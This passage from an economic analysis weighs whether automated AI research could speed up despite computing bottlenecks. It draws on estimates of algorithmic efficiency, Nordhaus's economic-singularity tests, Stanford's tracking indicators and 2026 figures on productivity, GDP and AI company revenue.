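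Davidson thinks it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and nearly as implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He therefore puts the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. Within that range, he expects bottlenecks to make little difference until labour has grown by several factors of ten. The table above supports him for a tenfold increase in labour, but for a thousandfold increase, an elasticity of 0.83 gives only a third as much output as an elasticity of 1.

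The forecasts differ less than the arguments behind them. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) by 100,000 in under a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who leans towards strong bottlenecks, puts the chance of the same software progress in a year at about 15 per cent.

### How fast software improves

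Ho gives that figure in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which collects competing estimates of algorithmic efficiency. Most researchers estimate it either by measuring how much less compute models need each year to reach a chosen level of performance, or by fitting a statistical model that relates performance to compute and date. Both methods usually show that the compute needed for a given performance falls several-fold a year, but the uncertainty is enormous.

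| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Comparing individual models can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were one month's progress, the same rate would compound to a gain of about 244 million-fold in a year. The two companies probably had different methods all along. The statistical models tend to leave out such differences, and Ho accepts that this could have made one of his own estimates of the growth rate up to nine times too high. None of the estimates fully covers post-training, the later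 stages such as reinforcement learning, because companies publish little about how much compute those stages use.

Ho suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data. Companies filter their text more carefully, pay specialists to write examples and have large models produce material for smaller ones to learn from. DistilBERT, an early small model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. The implied 33-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips could use the same method to make good models with less compute, but to improve its best model this way, it would need an even better one for that model to learn from.

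Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, even though GPT-5 was more capable. This is good evidence that a better model does not always need a bigger training run, but much weaker evidence that progress can continue without more computing, because the final run uses a small part of a company's computing. If nine-tenths of OpenAI's research and development computing went into experiments, the company could shrink its final run and still use far more computing to work out how.

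### Gains that appear only at large scale

An algorithm's efficiency advantage can also grow with the size of the training run. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small run, and its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in the run's size. A company that makes its runs a thousand times larger will see the advantage grow from 2-fold to 16-fold without any new ideas. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, this method alone will look like an efficiency gain of about 1.5-fold every year.

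Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues considered this possibility in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found the effect negligible in their data. They fitted statistical models to published systems, but newer systems also tended to use more compute, so it was hard to separate the gains from new ideas from the gains from larger training runs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute, and together all those tested saved less than 90 per cent. They then compared the Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network researchers commonly used for text before 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level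 of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level.

By extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers supplies 352-fold of it. A better rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which researchers adopted in 2022, supplies another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the total:

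ln(352 × 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ 0.88

Everything else they included accounts for a factor of about 2.6. If they are right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from two old ones whose benefit grew as runs got larger. Fixed hardware would stop that benefit from growing, so past efficiency figures would overstate what automated researchers could do without more chips. This also weakens Davidson's argument that software kept improving as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because part of the improvement would have come from the larger runs.

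But the networks in these experiments had at most 29 million adjustable numbers, and Ho calls it heroic to extend the results across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also left gains from better data out of their total because the published estimates were too uncertain. Their reconstruction ends in 2023, before reasoning models. They can explain less than a sixth of the total gain in an earlier estimate, which was 22,000-fold.

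Scale dependence can also help a laboratory that has a fixed but very large stock of chips. Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a new method may improve a model much more at a large compute budget than at a small one. If automated researchers found a successor to the Transformer with this property, they could use it at today's scale immediately, without waiting a decade for training runs to grow. But they would first have to recognize it, and a method that is only good at large scale may look ordinary in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly concludes that a software-only explosion is less likely if demonstrating the most important advances takes a lot of compute.

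Ho thinks these findings make an explosion somewhat less likely than he used to believe, but do not rule one out. Faster software progress raises the estimates of *r*, and dependence on training compute lowers them. It is unclear which correction is larger.

### What the evidence of 2026 can settle

Nobody has yet observed AI research speed up while computing stayed fixed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but the company's computing kept growing throughout. Tadepalli's objection about computing for experiments also still applies.

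The speedups so far are also too small to show whether there is a ceiling. Suppose AI has multiplied research labour by 2.5, as Kwa estimates for Anthropic. On fixed hardware and with equal weights, research would go 1.43 times as fast if the elasticity were 0.5, which would limit any speedup to a doubling, and 1.67 times as fast if it were 2, which would set no limit. METR's estimate of the acceleration has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

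Companies' spending could be more informative. In the CES model, an input that gets cheaper takes a larger share of spending if the elasticity is above 1 and a smaller share if it is below 1. AI has made some kinds of research labour much cheaper, so the hundredfold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models seems to be evidence of a high elasticity. But if that share grew from 0.1 to 10 per cent, most of the chips would still be left for experiments, and the new spending may have replaced work that people would otherwise have done. The relevant figure is the share of all research spending that goes to human and AI labour together. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research.

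New theory has not settled whether research can speed up without more computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two effects of better AI: each chip does more research, and fewer tasks need a person. Its model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing for training and experiments, so it can show when AI could replace human researchers but not whether the AI would have enough chips.

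Progress does not need faster processors at every step, because software has repeatedly cut the compute needed for a given result. But the evidence is too weak to support a forecast of a thousandfold speedup on today's chips. A better test may come soon, because Ord expects growth in companies' computing to slow from 2027. If it does, and companies keep adding automated researchers, a computing bottleneck should appear as slower progress per researcher. If progress keeps accelerating anyway, that would be the first strong evidence against a bottleneck.

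## Whether the economy shows it

If AI research keeps accelerating, people outside the laboratories should eventually see the effects in output, wages and profits. Government statisticians have tracked all three for decades, and AI companies can't redact the figures.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines an economic singularity as growth of more than 20 per cent a year. That is a fixed level, whereas the economic threshold requires a growth rate that keeps rising. The cost of computing fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2012 without making the whole economy grow faster. Nordhaus explains that an economy also needs food, energy and labour, so cheaper information transforms growth only if consumers or firms keep replacing other things with it.

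### Two routes to explosive growth

On the demand side, consumers could shift their spending towards information. Nordhaus imagines an economy that makes only information and handicrafts, with productivity growing at rates *h*₁ and *h*₂. The ratio of information's share of spending to handicrafts' share then changes each year by about:

(σ − 1) × (*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods. If σ is 1.25, and productivity grows by 10 per cent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, the ratio rises by 2.5 per cent a year. A sector with 2 per cent of spending would have 2.6 per cent after a decade, almost exactly as happened with computers after 2000. That increase in share adds only 0.06 percentage points to the growth of total consumption. Even if information eventually took all spending, growth would level off at 10 per cent.

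On the supply side, firms could replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software. This can accelerate without limit, because firms can use the extra output to make more capital:

growth of output = capital's share × (growth of capital's productivity + growth of the capital stock) + labour's share × growth of labour

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100 per cent and growth keeps speeding up. If it is below 1, capital's share shrinks, and output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce. Nordhaus simulated the first case with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital whose productivity rises by 10 per cent a year. Growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 per cent, and exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly,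 though workers receive a shrinking share of income.

### Nordhaus's tests and results

Nordhaus derived one test from the demand side and six from the supply side, and applied them to American data.

| Series | What a singularity would cause | Result up to 2012–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending (demand side) | A shift towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Negative. Shifts in spending slightly reduced growth |
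| Productivity growth | A rise | Negative. It averaged 1.3% a year from 1949, with a slight decline |
| Capital's share of income | A rise towards 100% | Positive. It rose about 0.47 points a year after 2000 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | An ever faster fall | Negative. The fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% |
| Capital per unit of output | A rapid rise | Negative. It fell 0.2% a year after 2000 |
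| Information capital's share of all capital | A rise towards 100% | Positive. Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% |
| Wages | Ever faster growth | Negative. Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

Five of Nordhaus's seven tests are negative. He found that if past trends continued at a constant pace, capital's share would not reach 80 per cent until about 2100, and information capital would take even longer to dominate. These dates are weaker evidence than the test results, because the hypothesis he was testing predicts that the trends will accelerate.

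Official figures could also miss some of the gains from new technology. Nordhaus replies that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology, so most of its benefits appear in the productivity of those businesses. Consumers' purchases of it come to about 2.5 per cent of GDP. He says that if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year, his upper bound, they would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 points, but multiplying the two figures gives 0.25 points. That is a meaningful error when growth is 1.3 per cent, but it is far too small to hide a singularity.

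### The same series in 2026

In the journal version, Nordhaus (2021) replaced the tests of capital prices and wages with tests of how easily capital substitutes for labour and how much productivity growth goes unmeasured. He still concluded that the singularity was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now tracks twelve series. Five update three of his indicators, and the other seven are new, including interest rates and electricity generation. The lab leaves out capital per unit of output because the expected direction is unclear. If machines could run the economy without people, each unit of capital might produce more, and the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's negative result for this ratio is therefore less informative than it looked.

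| Rating, July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share in particular industries, counted along the whole supply chain |

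The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". For each series, its researchers simulate how it might have moved if the trend had gone flat in 2010. They count a recent one-year average as mild evidence if it is above 80 per cent of the simulations, and as strong evidence if it is above 95 per cent. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve would reach one of these ratings by chance. Six did, though several overlap. But both series with strong ratings were already rising before 2019 and have continued that trend, which is enough to earn a high rating under this method.

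Growth has picked up since July. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the annual rate was revised up to 4.3 per cent from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent. One quarter is weak evidence, since the rate has ranged from 0.1 to 4.3 per cent since the start of 2025.

Some of the growth also came from building AI rather than using it. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that the investment projected through 2027 is consistent with investors expecting a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

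Productivity is more informative than output. The quarterly figure in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) predates the GDP revision and may be revised up. Productivity rose 2.1 per cent over a full year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. At the faster rate it doubles in 32 years instead of 47. This is a real improvement, but it began three years before ChatGPT came out, and growth in the latest year was no faster than the average since late 2019.

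Labour's share of output fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. That leaves 47 per cent for capital, whose share would take another 70 years to reach 80 per cent at Nordhaus's rate of 0.47 points a year. Real hourly pay rose only 1.0 per cent over the year. Much as Nordhaus found in 2015, income is moving towards capital, but productivity and wages are not surging.

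The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, was more optimistic in February. Fortune (2026) reports his estimate that productivity grew about 2.7 per cent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and his view that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. At the time, forecasters expected growth of 3.7 per cent for the last quarter of 2025. The figure for that quarter is now 0.2 per cent, which weakens part of the support for his estimate. In July, his lab's tracker showed no break in labour productivity growth.

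### Why output can lag behind AI's abilities

Jones observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that an ordinary desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years. He argues that this is because production consists of "weak links", tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest ones limit total output. For example, a hospital can't make up for a shortage of nurses by buying faster scanners.

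Suppose half of an economy's tasks belong to machines and half to people, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If *M* and *H* are the amounts of machine work and human work done, both starting at 1, then:

output = 1 ÷ (½/*M* + ½/*H*)

Let machine work grow by 10 per cent a year and human work by 1 per cent.

| Year | Machine work | Human work | Output | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
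| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 20 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| 40 | 45 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.3% |

Growth falls by three-quarters even though the machines never slow down. By year 40, machine work is so abundant that an infinite supply of it would raise output by only about 3 per cent. Growth stays high only if machines keep taking over tasks from people.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that 87 per cent of American businesses' productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have been lost if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving as they did. When they project the historical pattern of automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes in their model would become infinite around 2060.

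These forecasts rest on weak data, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they call "heroic". Their fast case also assumes that AI will automate work no faster than the computer industry did. Bayesian Investor (2026) argues in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* that automation will come sooner, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of their disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links.

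Slow growth today is also limited reassurance that explosive growth isn't coming. In the model, growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, so the economy could look fairly ordinary until late in the process.

A simpler reason for the lag is that people still use AI for little of their work. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites research showing that people used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. If it made people 30 per cent more productive during those hours, total output would be only 1.7 per cent higher. More recent surveys conflict on whether use is growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* lists one in which use at work has fallen and two in which it is still rising towards 50 per cent of workers.

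### Software, profits and jobs

AI has had its largest effect on programming, but even there much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose findings MIT Sloan reported in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Weak links would produce this gap between coding and releases. If coding were about 36 per cent of the work behind a release, doing it 2.8 times as fast would speed up releases by 30 per cent. The lack of a corresponding rise in downloads suggests another limit, since more software does not give people more time to use it.

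Businesses are adopting AI steadily. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, with no change to the question. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were deploying AI agents at scale, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Because that figure counts firms, it would not reflect larger gains at those that already had some.

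In their August update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This fits Vinge's expectation that machines would take over skilled work, though a general fall in hiring for those occupations could also affect beginners first. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would show that firms need fewer junior workers, which can happen without faster economic growth.

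### Revenue, the fastest series

Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. He likes revenue as a measure because it is hard to game. A change in the mix of companies explains much of the apparent acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic became a larger part of the total, even if neither company sped up.

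AI companies' revenue is still small compared with the economy. Reuters, citing a source, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Together that is about 0.4 per cent of an American economy of more than $30 trillion. Another year of 4.7-fold growth would bring it to about 2 per cent. Some of this money comes from abroad or replaces other spending, but unless growth slows, the revenue will become obvious in national output before many more years pass.

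### How much growth would change the judgement

Ordinary growth is good evidence that the economy has not crossed the economic threshold, but weak evidence about whether AI research has sped up, because the few companies doing that research account for so little of national output. Anthropic's research could have doubled in speed, as METR estimates, without measurably changing national productivity.

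It would be reasonable to change the verdict on the economy if American productivity growth averaged at least 4 per cent over three years, with each year faster than the one before. That is almost twice the average since 2019, and three years is long enough to smooth out most quarterly swings. Growth that rose to 4 per cent and stayed there would be an extraordinary boom but not a continuing acceleration. Growth above 20 per cent for several years would by itself meet Nordhaus's definition.

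This standard would give a late signal. If productivity growth doubled every three years from its present 2.2 per cent, the three-year average would take about four years to reach 4 per cent. By then annual growth would be about 5.5 per cent, and it would pass 20 per cent less than six years later.
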